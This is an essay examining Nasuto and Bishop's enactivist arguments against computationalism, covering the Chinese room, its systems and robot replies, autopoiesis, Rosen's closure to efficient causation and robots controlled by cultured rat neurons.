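# Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop on enactivism, second-order cybernetics and machine understanding

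## The authors, computationalism and the Chinese room

Slawomir Nasuto, of the University of Reading, and J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, are critics of the idea that a mind is a program running on a brain. In joint papers from 2005 to 2026 they argue that cognition is the activity of a living, self-maintaining body in its world, and that no machine comes to understand anything just by running a program, however well it behaves. They draw on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980, and on enactivism, which treats perception as a form of action. Four of their papers carry the argument:

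- A 2005 paper in the journal *Kybernetes* connects enactive perception with second-order cybernetics, the study of control and communication that counts the observer as part of the system.
- Nasuto and Bishop's *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, which they presented at a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki, argues that a robot body alone does not rescue a computer from Searle's argument, and that machines with living tissue in them fare no better unless their makers take the body seriously.
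- Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues' *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room* (2015), with Etienne Roesch and Matthew Spencer of Reading as co-authors, develops the same case for robots under the control of living neurons and for rodents under remote control.
- Bishop and Nasuto's *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) turns to computation itself, which they treat as an observer's description of a physical system, and ties consciousness to metabolism instead.

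Nasuto brought laboratory experience to the partnership. He and a team at Reading grew cultures of tens of thousands of neurons, taken from the cortex of foetal rats, on plates with 64 electrodes. Nasuto and Bishop report that the cells formed several kinds of working synapses, including some that respond to acetylcholine, a chemical that many neuroscientists link to memory, learning and attention. One of the cultures steered a small wheeled robot.

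Bishop, who works on the philosophy of AI, edited *Views into the Chinese Room* (2002) with John Preston. The book collects twenty new essays, including one by Searle. Most of them criticise Searle's argument, according to *Output*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. In his own chapter, Bishop attacks the program theory of mind with a different argument. According to another review, by the computer scientist William Rapaport, Bishop argues that if running a program were enough for conscious experience, experience would be everywhere, which Bishop takes to be absurd.

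### Computationalism

Computationalism is the view that mental states are computational states, so that running the right program is enough for a mind. Philosophers also call it the computational theory of mind or computational functionalism, and Searle called it "strong AI". The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic defence of it in the 1960s. Bishop and Nasuto reconstruct his reasoning from three observations.

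Putnam's first observation concerns Turing machines, idealised devices that read and write symbols according to a fixed table of rules. The same Turing machine can run on very different hardware, because only the table matters. His second is that psychological states seem similar. A human and an octopus can both be in pain, although their nervous systems have little in common. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. His third is that a psychological state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and withdraw. Putnam concluded that the best explanation of these observations is that a Turing machine specifies the relevant functional states, and with them the creature's psychology.

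This is an inference to the best explanation, so it can be reasonable and still be wrong. Mousetraps also come in many materials and are also defined by what they do, yet nobody infers that a mousetrap is a computation. But one can test the conclusion, at least in thought. If the right program is enough for understanding, it is enough in anything that can run it, whether silicon or carbon. A single case of the right program running without understanding would therefore refute the view.

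### The argument

Searle set out to construct such a case. His immediate target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program answers that he did not, although the story never says so. It derives this answer from a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that the machine literally understood the story.

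In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines running a computer program by hand while locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing more than he has.

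The argument has the following form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, with "computationalism" here in place of "strong AI":

1. If computationalism is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore computationalism is false.

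In 1984 Searle added a more general version. He argued that programs are purely formal and deal only in syntax, the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them. Minds also have contents, or semantics, in that their thoughts are about something. Since syntax is not enough for semantics, running a program is not enough for having a mind. The story of the room supports the claim that syntax is not enough.

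Margaret Boden objected to the Chinese room argument in 1988 that a running program is more than syntax, because it makes things happen in a machine and so has a "toehold in semantics". Nasuto and colleagues develop a version of this objection in which the rule-book lets Searle call on Google Translate, so that his working notes come out in English. Over time he would pick up Chinese, as people do with a bilingual dictionary, and a processor could do the same if it understood its instructions as Searle understands English. They deny that it does. Following Wittgenstein, they distinguish following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with one, and say that a processor understands its program no more than a stream understands its way downhill.

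That is plausible about processors, but it doesn't settle the matter. David Chalmers parodies Searle's general argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not enough to make a crumbly cake. His point is that a running program is a physical process with effects of its own. Computationalists also don't have to hold that the processor understands anything, since a single neuron doesn't understand English either.

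Searle accepts that machines can think, since brains are machines and they think. On his account, "only a machine could think". He allows that an artefact might think if it reproduced the relevant causal powers of the brain, perhaps with a different chemistry, and he accepts computer models as tools for studying the mind. He even grants that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that human beings think and can also be described as running some program. But he denies that anything thinks *solely* because it runs the right program. Bishop and Nasuto keep to this position and leave open whether artificial consciousness is possible.

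### The systems reply and Haugeland's Hao

Defenders of the best-known objection, the systems reply, accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese. They argue that the whole system does, which also includes the rule-book, the notes and the stores of symbols. The first premise of the numbered argument is about whatever *system* runs the program, and the second is about Searle. If these are different things, the conclusion does not follow.

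Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rule-book and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

John Haugeland, in a chapter of the 2002 volume, objected to that last step. He compares the man who has memorised the program to a patient with multiple personalities. One personality, Searle, speaks English. The other, whom Haugeland names Hao, reads and writes fluent Chinese, knows no English and is otherwise "deaf, dumb, blind, and paralyzed". Haugeland sees no reason to conclude that Hao doesn't understand what he reads. According to Haugeland, Searle's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "in". The program is in Searle in the sense that his brain carries it out,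 but it does not follow that Searle understands whatever the program understands. Jack Copeland makes a similar point with the example of catching a cricket ball, where parts of the brain may solve the necessary equations even though the person catching the ball could not.

Searle anticipated a version of this argument in 1980. He replied that the two subsystems are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that Hao understands, but a weaker one to Haugeland, who needs only the possibility that Hao does. If asked in Chinese what he had for breakfast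 or what he thinks of Mao, the man with the memorised program would not give Searle's answers. If anybody means the answers he does give, it is somebody other than Searle, so Searle's report that he understands nothing is testimony from the wrong person.

Nasuto and colleagues reply with an example in which Searle hears a joke first in Chinese and then in English. In Chinese he may produce the right response, but he does not get the joke or feel any laughter. They compare this to a small child laughing at adult jokes without really understanding them. When he hears the joke in English, he may well laugh because he understands it. They hold that Searle running the Hao program differs in kind from Searle speaking English, and that an outside observer could not detect the difference. Following the philosopher Galen Strawson, they consider this difference in conscious experience central to understanding.

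This reply largely assumes what it should prove. It needs the premises that understanding a joke involves a certain conscious feeling and that nobody has that feeling when Searle runs the program. The example supports only the weaker claim that *Searle* doesn't have it, which Haugeland had already granted. If Hao were a second mind, his amusement would be as hidden from Searle as a stranger's. Moving from "Searle feels nothing" to "nobody feels anything" requires already believing that running a program produces no experience, which a computationalist about experience will not concede.

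The premise about feeling is also open to doubt. Larry Hauser, also writing in the 2002 volume, argues that a person can understand without feeling that they understand, and Rapaport agrees. Someone who has heard a joke forty times still gets it but feels nothing. The child is a poor example too, because she has plenty of feeling but doesn't grasp what the words imply. An adult could discover this by asking her to explain the joke, so her behaviour does distinguish her from someone who understands it, provided that one looks beyond the laugh.

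Nasuto and colleagues could answer that by "understanding" they mean conscious understanding. Searle's later statements also make consciousness part of understanding, and Terry Horgan holds that the real moral of the Chinese room is that genuine thought about things requires states with a felt character. This position is consistent, but it changes the question to whether a program could give rise to experience. The joke then illustrates the answer they favour without giving independent support for it. The position also doesn't address the less demanding sense in which people credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words, usually without first settling what toddlers and dogs feel.

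In the same passage, Nasuto and colleagues offer a more promising idea, that Searle's English rests on his consciousness of his body and on his dealings with the world and with other people. Hao has no such dealings. He cannot see or eat a hamburger, and we can describe this difference without mentioning laughter.

### The robot reply

An engineer might hope to remove this difference. The robot reply says that if the program controlled a robot, with cameras and other sensors for input and motors for output, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Would such a machine, unlike the man in the room, understand?

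In their work on robots and hybrid animals, Nasuto and Bishop argue at length that the answer to that question is no. The thesis of the 2015 paper is that *if* the Chinese room argument holds, it also holds against robots and against machines that incorporate living tissue, at least as engineers currently build them. Nasuto and colleagues say that they are not trying to strengthen Searle's argument itself. Someone who thinks that Haugeland was right about Hao can therefore accept their conditional and draw no conclusion about robots from it. Nasuto and colleagues are less careful in the closing section, where they say they have demonstrated that neither kind of hybrid has any genuine understanding of the world. To demonstrate that, they would need either Searle's conclusion or an argument about bodies that works without it.

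## Perception as action, the observer and autonomy

Bishop and Nasuto began to develop an argument about bodies six years before the first zombie mouse paper. In *Second‐order cybernetics and enactive perception* (2005), they proposed an account of cognition that combines second-order cybernetics, the enactive view of perception and dynamical systems theory, all of which were already well established. They argued that the combination could overcome some weaknesses of classical models of cognition, and they offered it as a framework in which robotics research on cognitive systems could succeed.

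### The three ingredients

A standard example in cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, is the thermostat. It compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, thought that such descriptions left out the observer, who decided that the thermostat and the room make up one system, that temperature is the quantity that matters and that 20 degrees is the goal. He called the older field the cybernetics of observed systems and proposed a second-order cybernetics of *observing* systems. The phrase is a pun, because the person observing systems is also a system that observes.

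This raises the biological question of how an organism comes to observe anything at all. Von Foerster stressed that a nerve cell signals how strongly something stimulates it, but not what that thing is. The organism has to get that information from elsewhere, and its own movement is one possible source. In *Cybernetics and embodied cognition*, published in the same journal, Ziemke (2005) argued that von Foerster's work on these sensorimotor mechanisms was still highly relevant to embodied cognition and to robots.

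Movement is central to the enactive view of perception. In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë based an account of vision on sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways sensation changes as the perceiver moves. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, gives the example of a sponge, whose softness a person can feel only by squeezing it.

Vision works in a similar way. Suppose a round plate and an oval tray, twice as long as it is wide, lie on a table. Someone looks at them from some distance away and 30 degrees above the table top. From there, anything lying flat keeps its full width but appears half as deep, because the sine of 30 degrees is one half. The plate therefore has an oval outline, twice as wide as it is high, and the tray, if it points away from the viewer, has a round one. When the viewer walks a quarter of the way round the table, the plate's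 outline stays the same, but the tray's becomes an oval four times as wide as it is high. The viewer can tell the true shapes from how each outline responds to the walk, but not from the first two outlines alone. On O'Regan and Noë's account, seeing that the plate is round consists in a practical grasp of such regularities. Noë holds that our ability to perceive is "constituted by" this knowledge and doesn't merely depend on it.

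Some experimental evidence supports this view. Pak cites a study by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which only one kitten of each pair received visual input that depended on its own movements. The kittens that were moved passively did not learn to recognise the edge of a drop. This is good evidence that perception needs active movement to develop, but weaker evidence that perception *consists* in knowing how sensation depends on movement, since a program could also work out the shape of the tray from a series of photographs and a record of the camera's positions. Nasuto and Bishop themselves later criticised the sensorimotor account as too thin to explain understanding.

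The third ingredient is mathematical. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to a law. If x(t) stands for the state of the system at time t, the law f gives the state a moment later:

x(t + dt) = f(x(t))

It takes skill to choose quantities for which this holds. For a pendulum, angle and velocity together are enough, but angle alone is not, because the pendulum passes through the same angle in both directions. The pendulum follows its path without storing any description of it. Pak's example of catching a fly ball applies the same idea to behaviour. The catcher moves so that the ball keeps rising in her view at a constant speed and its image grows at a constant rate. Her running changes what she sees, which in turn changes how she runs. If she keeps both rates constant, she meets the ball without calculating where it will land.

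Dynamical systems theory can describe a brain, a body and their surroundings as one system, without stored symbols. This doesn't rule out that brains compute, because a digital computer is also a physical system whose states change according to a law. By 2011 Nasuto and Bishop had accepted that the mathematics doesn't settle the matter. They wrote that the choice between symbols, neural networks and continuous dynamics concerns the best formal means of capturing regularities in the world. That choice leaves open how those regularities come to mean anything to the system.

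### Whose goal is it?

In their 2005 paper, Bishop and Nasuto criticised evolutionary robotics, in which researchers evolve robot controllers instead of writing them. They argued that this approach leaves two issues unresolved: teleology (what makes behaviour purposeful) and autonomy (a system's setting of its own goals and limits). They held that their own framework allowed for a solution to both.

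A simple example, which is not theirs, shows the difficulty. An experimenter wants a small wheeled robot that avoids walls. She generates a hundred random controllers, lets each drive the robot for a minute, and scores it by multiplying the robot's speed by its distance from the nearest wall. A robot that stands still or scrapes along a wall scores nothing. She keeps the ten best controllers, copies them with small random changes, and repeats the process for a few hundred generations. By the end, the robot drives around the pen and turns away from every wall.

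The experimenter's scoring rule sets the standard of success for this robot. If she had divided speed by distance from the walls instead of multiplying the two, the same procedure would have bred a robot that stays close to walls, and nothing about the robot would make either result a mistake. If the finished robot starts bumping into things, it fails by her standard, but the robot itself is no worse off unless it breaks. In von Foerster's terms, an observer who says that the robot wants to avoid walls has supplied the goal and then described the robot as if it had that goal.

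A mouse's fear of cats is also the product of many generations of selection, yet nobody concludes that the fear belongs to natural selection instead of the mouse. This is a serious objection to the idea that a goal must be borrowed if a selection process produced it. The best answer is that natural selection works without anyone keeping score. A mouse that doesn't eat dies, whereas the robot's score affects its future only because the experimenter reads it and acts on it.

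In 2011, Nasuto and Bishop wrote that robots controlled by a Turing machine have at best "as-if" autonomy and teleology, a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and merely reflect the wishes and goals of their designers. On their account, nothing inherently compels such a machine to do anything, whereas living agents are made to act by drives at every level, down to the metabolic needs of single cells. Explaining purpose therefore depends on explaining what it is for a system to keep itself going.

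### Autopoiesis, closure and autonomy

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis for the continuous self-production of a living system. A cell's enzymes build its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that they can work. As parts wear out, the other parts replace them. Bishop and Nasuto contrast this with allopoietic systems such as clocks, robots and computers, whose components somebody else makes and assembles. Autopoiesis is related to second-order cybernetics, since Maturana published an early version of his theory in 1970 as a report of von Foerster's laboratory. *From Cybernetics to Second-Order Cybernetics* (2010) argues that histories of cognitive science have largely ignored the roots of enactivism.

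Organisational closure is a broader notion than autopoiesis. A system has it if its processes produce and sustain one another. Mossio, in *Closure, causal*, adds that the processes together help to determine the conditions under which the whole can exist. A closed system in this sense can still depend on its surroundings, as a cell depends on a constant supply of food. Nasuto and Bishop treat autopoiesis as the minimal organisation of single-celled life, and say that closure also characterises multicellular organisms, nervous systems and even social systems. A social system such as a club can sustain itself without physically producing its members.

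Enactivists hope to explain autonomy through closure. If a system's processes must keep one another going, some events will help them and others will harm them, so things can go well or badly by a standard that no designer set. This step is philosophical and open to doubt. A candle flame also sustains itself, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but few people would say that a candle has goals.

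Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno find it intuitive that cognition has to do with sensorimotor interaction "rather than" with the processes by which a body constructs itself. They call the thesis that autopoiesis is necessary for cognition "conceptually uncomfortable", and awkward for robotics too, because it implies that artefacts that don't construct themselves can't be cognitive. Nasuto and Bishop reply that this move away from closure is unjustified, and suspect that it rests either on convenience or on a confusion between organisational closure and autopoiesis.

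Nasuto and Bishop are right that autopoiesis and closure differ, and that one can stop requiring autopoiesis and still require closure. But the distinction doesn't help their case much. If a social system can be closed without making its own material parts, perhaps a robot can too. Their further complaint that robotics disregards the "material self-constructing processes" of the body is about autopoiesis, the narrower notion, which they need in order to rule out robots.

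### Can a Turing machine be autonomous?

The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst made a similar point about computers in 2017, when they argued that a physical Turing machine can meet the enactivists' own criteria for autonomy. Dewhurst explains the argument on the iCog blog with two thermostats. One has its sensor in one house and its radiator in another, so it has a clear input and output. The other has both in the same house, where the radiator warms the air, the air affects the sensor and the sensor controls the radiator. This second thermostat is functionally closed, because its workings form a loop and any choice of a beginning or end would be arbitrary. A Turing machine that reads from one tape and writes on another resembles the first thermostat. An ordinary Turing machine is closed like the second, because it reads and writes on the same tape, so what it writes affects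 what it reads later.

Dewhurst discusses two further criteria. Self-determination requires that a system's own structure, rather than an outside instruction, determines what it does. He thinks computers meet this criterion, because a program has its effect only on a machine with the right structure. Precariousness requires that a system's continued existence depends on its own organisation. Present computers typically fail this criterion, since people power and repair them, but Dewhurst attributes this to their design. He can imagine a computer that looks for its own energy and maintains its own structure.

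Enactivists can answer that a loop of influence is much weaker than closure as they define it. The marks on a tape affect the reading head, but they don't produce or maintain it. Yet the nervous system, one of their main examples of closure, also looks like a loop of influence, since what an animal senses and how it moves depend on each other. If that is enough for closure, the thermostat has it too. A doorbell passes the test of self-determination just as easily, because its response to a finger depends on its own structure.

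On the remaining point, precariousness, Dewhurst offers only an imagined machine. Bishop and Nasuto could accept that such a machine would be autonomous, since they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. They would add that its autonomy came from keeping itself in existence, and that running a program was only one of the ways it did so.

### Rosen's closure to efficient causation

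In 2026 Bishop and Nasuto turned to a stricter notion from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen revived Aristotle's distinction between a material cause, such as the marble of a statue, and an efficient cause, such as the sculptor. In the equation b = f(a), he read the input a as the material cause of b and the function f as its efficient cause. He said that an organism is a material system closed to efficient causation, meaning that it produces every efficient cause within it.

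Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out the reasoning in three steps. Metabolism turns nutrients A into the cell's network of products B, and the efficient cause is f, which includes the enzymes:

B = f(A)

Enzymes don't last, so something has to make new ones. Rosen called this function repair, Φ:

f = Φ(B)

But then something has to make Φ as well, and he called that function replication, β:

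Φ = β(f)

This regress could go on for ever. Rosen stopped it by identifying β with B, which the cell already produces, so the system produces each of the three makers. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) disputes Rosen's suggestion that the existence of a suitable β follows from the rest of the construction, and instead treats its existence as a postulate about living things.

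*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes a chemical counterpart to the abstract scheme. Three substances, S, T and U, come from outside, and the system uses them to make both of its catalysts, STU and SU. In the first reaction, catalysed by STU, S and T combine into ST. Because STU breaks down, a second reaction, catalysed by SU, makes more of it from ST and U. A third reaction, also catalysed by STU, makes SU from S and U.

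Bishop and Nasuto argue that this kind of closure separates living things from every mechanism. They accept that each enzyme works mechanically but deny that metabolism as a whole is a machine. They report that Aloisius Louie, Rosen's former student, proved that a system has closure to efficient causation either completely or not at all, and they conclude that gradually adding mechanical parts cannot produce it. They compare the attempt to stacking bricks to reach the Moon, and they call the irreducibility of living organisation to mechanism "a proven mathematical result".

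The conclusion about gradual addition does not follow from the premise. A fence either encloses a field or doesn't, yet a farmer completes it one panel at a time. In the chemical example, a system with only the first two reactions is open because its SU has to come from outside, and adding the third reaction closes it. Something similar presumably happened at the origin of life, when nonliving chemistry gave rise to cells.

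Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, quotes Rosen's view that machines show a "characteristic absence of closed chains of efficient causation". If that is part of what "machine" means, it is true but unsurprising that organisms are not machines. But neuroscientists usually use "mechanism" to mean organised parts whose activities produce some effect, and such parts can be arranged in a loop.

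### Can a computer model closure?

Rosen also concluded that no Turing machine could simulate a model of a system closed to efficient causation. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) call closure itself uncontroversial but say that this corollary about mechanisms and simulation has led to much argument. Bishop and Nasuto cite two of these researchers, Juan Carlos Letelier and Athel Cornish-Bowden, among others, in support of Rosen. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) notes that claims that autopoiesis is beyond computation are difficult to prove from the theory of autopoiesis alone, and that their supporters often derive them from Rosen's result.

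Mossio and colleagues answered Rosen by solving his equations. They used the lambda calculus, a formal language that can compute exactly what Turing machines can compute. In it, the same expression can serve as a function in one place and as the input to a function in another. If fA means "f applied to A", the equations become:

fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ

Putting the first and the third into the second gives:

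f = ((fA)f)(fA)

This equation has a solution even though it defines f in terms of itself. Let G be the function that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The equation then becomes f = Gf, so f must be a fixed point of G, meaning something that G leaves unchanged. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that produces a fixed point for any function. So f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. In programming terms, three programs write one another in a circle, which is ordinary recursion.

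Rosen argued that any attempt to simulate closure leads to an infinite regress. Mossio and colleagues reply that a finite program can describe an endless process. They suggest that Rosen may have been formally correct if only programs that eventually halt count as computable, but that definition would exclude many useful programs, such as operating systems, which aren't supposed to halt.

Louie and others defended Rosen by arguing that the loop is impredicative, meaning roughly that it defines something by reference to a collection that includes it. Mossio and colleagues deny that the loop is impredicative, and they point out that some impredicative systems are computable. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had used the argument from impredicativity themselves, later accepted that impredicativity doesn't necessarily imply non-computability. Bishop and Nasuto's 2026 paper doesn't cite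 the lambda-calculus solution. Stepney, reviewing the dispute in 2025, wrote that "the argument still rages", and *Naturalizing relevance realization* still defends a non-computational view of agency that builds on Rosen. But the claim that his equations have no computable solution is false, since Mossio and colleagues produced one.

Mossio and colleagues also concede that life is "definitely not computable" if computing it means modelling it in Rosen's sense. This concession is more useful to Bishop and Nasuto than the claim it replaces. Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modelling it, which requires efficient causes that correspond to those of the original. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, its reading head, and no machine yet built produces its own reading head by computing. In a simulated cell, the enzymes become data, and the simulation doesn't produce the hardware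 that runs it. This supports the view that simulating a cell doesn't make a computer self-producing. The argument needs no category theory, however, and it wouldn't apply to a machine that built and repaired its own processor.

The equations, their solution and whatever Louie derives from his definitions are mathematics, but whether real cells satisfy the equations is a biological question. Mossio and colleagues doubt that cells satisfy them exactly as Rosen wrote them. In the third equation, enzymes are the raw material for Φ, which one might identify with the nucleic acids, but cells use enzymes to make nucleic acids, not as the raw material for them. Mossio and colleagues also suspect that a complete theory of life may not be computable for other reasons, such as the turbulent chemistry inside a cell, though they admit that no formal argument shows this. The claim that closure gives a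 system its own goals or makes it conscious is a further interpretation, which no theorem about functions could establish.

Rosen is an awkward ally for enactivists in another way. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, argues that Rosen's case against computability assumes that a model of a living system can leave out change over time and the material the system is made of. Enactivists can't accept either assumption. The second is especially uncomfortable for Bishop and Nasuto, whose main complaint about computationalism is that it treats the material as irrelevant.

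## Why sensors and living neurons are not enough

Bishop and Nasuto apply their contrast between self-producing and manufactured systems to robots by distinguishing two kinds of embodiment. In weak embodiment, as they defined it in 2026, a controller is joined to a body, sensors and motors that somebody else made. In strong embodiment, the system's activity produces and sustains the body and its control. The distinction goes back to a 2001 paper by Tom Ziemke. In 2015, Nasuto and colleagues suggested that strong embodiment is necessary for understanding.

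Other philosophers of embodiment set weaker requirements. Stapleton, in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, argues that some details of our physiology matter fundamentally to cognition, and that an artificial system would need an *internal* body to be cognitive in the way we are. An engineer might be able to build such a body, but strong embodiment also requires the body to keep producing itself.

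### The argument about robots

The two zombie mouse papers contain the following argument:

1. Sensors and motors only give a program more symbols to handle.
2. For symbols to mean something to a system, they must be grounded in the states and needs of its own body as well as in the outside world.
3. A formal system has no bodily states or needs.
4. Therefore a robot controlled by a program does not understand anything.

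The first premise is Searle's answer to the robot reply. Suppose the camera's readings reach the man in the room as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he returns move the robot's arm. His rule-book gets thicker, but he has no idea that he is moving an arm. Nasuto and Bishop add that anyone who credits such a robot with a mind should also credit a modern car with one, since it too has sensors and a computer. Some roboticists reply that today's robots have too few sensors. Nasuto and Bishop answer that adding touch sensors or a sense of limb position would only mean larger rule-books and more numbers to correlate.

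This premise has the same weakness as the original Chinese room argument, since it relies on the man's failure to understand, and his understanding may not be the one that matters. Only the second and third premises are new.

The third is true of programs but doubtful of robots. A program, considered as a list of rules, has neither bodily needs nor weight, but a robot that runs it has weight and a battery that goes flat. Nasuto and Bishop could answer that a flat battery isn't a need in the relevant sense, because the robot starts again when someone recharges it, whereas a mouse without food breaks down permanently. That difference is real, but it separates weak from strong embodiment and doesn't depend on whether the controller follows formal rules. Dewhurst's self-maintaining computer, if anyone built it, would be strongly embodied, like the mouse.

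### "Are you hungry?"

To support the second premise, Nasuto and Bishop imagine that the people outside the room ask Searle, in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" Nasuto and Bishop accept that he can answer questions about the outside world, because the rule-book records which symbols go together, and computers are already good at finding such patterns. But they think he has no way to say whether he is hungry, whether he likes the story or how it makes him feel. They add that if the people outside lock the door and wait, Searle will die, because he cannot ask for food or water in Chinese. He could still discuss the hunger of the people outside, because to him that is a fact about the outside world.

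But the rule-book could easily include a rule that returns the Chinese for "A little, I skipped breakfast". Searle stipulated that his replies are as good as a native speaker's, and a native speaker could answer the question. Nasuto and Bishop exclude such a rule by assuming that the rule-book covers only external objects. Searle's story contains no such restriction, and a questioner could easily tell a room that followed it from a native speaker.

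Without the restriction, the example shows only that the answer would not report Searle's hunger, since he would hand out the same symbols before and after lunch. Nasuto and Bishop need more than this, because Haugeland would say that the question was never addressed to Searle. If Hao exists, he has no stomach, so his honest answer would be that he never gets hungry.

Suppose we change the story so that Searle wears a blood-sugar sensor, which sends a Chinese symbol into the room when he needs to eat. The rule-book can now make the answer depend on his actual state, and the people outside can send in a sandwich at the right time. He still doesn't know what he has told them, so the real issue isn't whether he can report his hunger. Nasuto and Bishop would treat the sensor as one more source of symbols, and on their own terms they would be right. Their main claim is that hunger has to *matter*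 to whatever is doing the understanding. The hunger question illustrates this claim well but gives little reason to believe it, and even less reason to think that understanding a sentence about bridges or prime numbers requires a body that can starve.

### Sensation and movement

Nasuto and Bishop make the same demand of other enactivists. They criticise the early sensorimotor account of O'Regan and Noë, in the form that roboticists adopted. O'Regan and Noë have since developed their views in different directions. The account suits robotics because a robot can also have sensorimotor contingencies, which are patterns in how sensation changes with movement. If only the pattern matters, a metal hand with the same pattern will do as well as a living one. Nasuto and Bishop see this as a return to computationalism, because it treats bodies as interchangeable in the way computationalism treats hardware.

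Nasuto and Bishop then ask why pairing sensation with movement should ground meaning if pairing sensation with sensation does not. A woman who squeezes a sponge feels it give way as her fingers close. If she watches someone else squeeze it, she sees it shrink and hears the water run out. On the view that bodies are interchangeable, both cases consist of groups of neurons that are active together, and that view doesn't explain why one kind of pairing should be special. They also mention the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in front of a volunteer while stroking the volunteer's own hand out of sight. Volunteers report feeling that the rubber hand is theirs, although the only match is between sight and touch.

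Movement is special because the perceiver controls it. If two sensations occur together, each may be an effect of something else. But someone who turns her head, stops and turns it back can find out which changes in the scene depend on her. She is doing an experiment rather than just watching events. A robot can do experiments too, though. Control explains why movement is so useful for learning about the world, but it doesn't settle whether anything a robot learns has meaning for it.

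Nasuto and Bishop conclude that either the body matters for more than the patterns it delivers, or sensorimotor laws involve more than associations. In both cases, they say, whatever is missing must lie in the organism's biology, down to the metabolism of single cells. They reach this second conclusion too quickly, since control over one's own movements is also more than association and isn't obviously biological. They consider sensorimotor coupling important and perhaps necessary for understanding, but never sufficient.

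### A robot with living neurons

If machines need biology to understand, an engineer might try adding living cells. Nasuto's team at Reading did this with cultures of rat neurons, grown by seeding loose cells on an 8-by-8 grid of electrodes. Within about a day the cells formed a densely connected layer, and within a week they were firing spontaneously. Over the following weeks, bursts of activity spread across the whole culture, which matured after about a month.

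The team then connected a culture to its wheeled robot, which drove around in a pen. The robot's ultrasonic sensors measured the distance to obstacles, and the equipment turned these readings into electrical pulses for the neurons. One computer used machine learning to pick out relevant features of the neurons' response, and another sent commands to the wheels. The papers call a robot controlled by living nerve cells an "animat", and this one managed simple obstacle avoidance. Nasuto and Bishop compare it to a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple imaginary robot whose sensors more or less directly drive its motors.

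Nasuto and Bishop nevertheless treat animats as serious candidates for understanding. The connections between an animat's cultured neurons start out random and come to resemble those of cortex in some respects. Steve Potter's group at Georgia Tech also trained an animat by making the electrical stimulation depend on what it had just done, until it settled into moving in a direction the researchers had chosen. Nasuto and Bishop think that, in principle, such training could produce any association, including the right Chinese answers to Chinese questions.

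They deny that even this animat would understand Chinese, for two reasons. First, its training would impose rules that are arbitrary relative to the neurons' own biology. Second, the animat barely has a body, an objection that relies on work by two enactivists about a brain in a vat.

### The brain in a vat

In the usual philosophical story, surgeons keep a brain alive in a tank while a supercomputer feeds it the signals it would normally receive, and its owner notices no difference. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, work out what such a tank would have to do. The brain is about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body gets from oxygen, and its needs change from moment to moment with its activity. The tank would therefore need a circulation that responds locally to active neurons. In a body, the brain also helps to control its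 own fuel supply, for instance by triggering the release of hormones that raise blood sugar, so the tank would have to respond to the brain as well as supply it. The signals sent along the optic nerve would also have to change with every eye movement the brain tried to make.

Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat "would be no vat at all", because it would have to be a surrogate body that regulates itself, responds to the brain and can interact with the world. The animat's dish of nutrients, connected by cable to a robot, falls far short of that.

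Cosmelli and Thompson's argument is more compatible with engineering than its use against the animat suggests. They allow that a brain with a good enough vat would have some kind of subjective experience, realised by the brain and the vat together. In their story, bioengineers build the vat. The finished system must regulate itself, but it doesn't matter who assembled it.

The argument is also about brains, which die within minutes without blood, so a further argument is needed to show that something not made of neurons requires the same kind of support. Even for brains, a critic can say that the body merely keeps consciousness going, as a power station keeps a lamp lit, without being part of it. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody yet knows how to separate what causes consciousness from what constitutes it, because brain and body affect each other in so many ways. They offer their view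 as a default assumption, which is reasonable.

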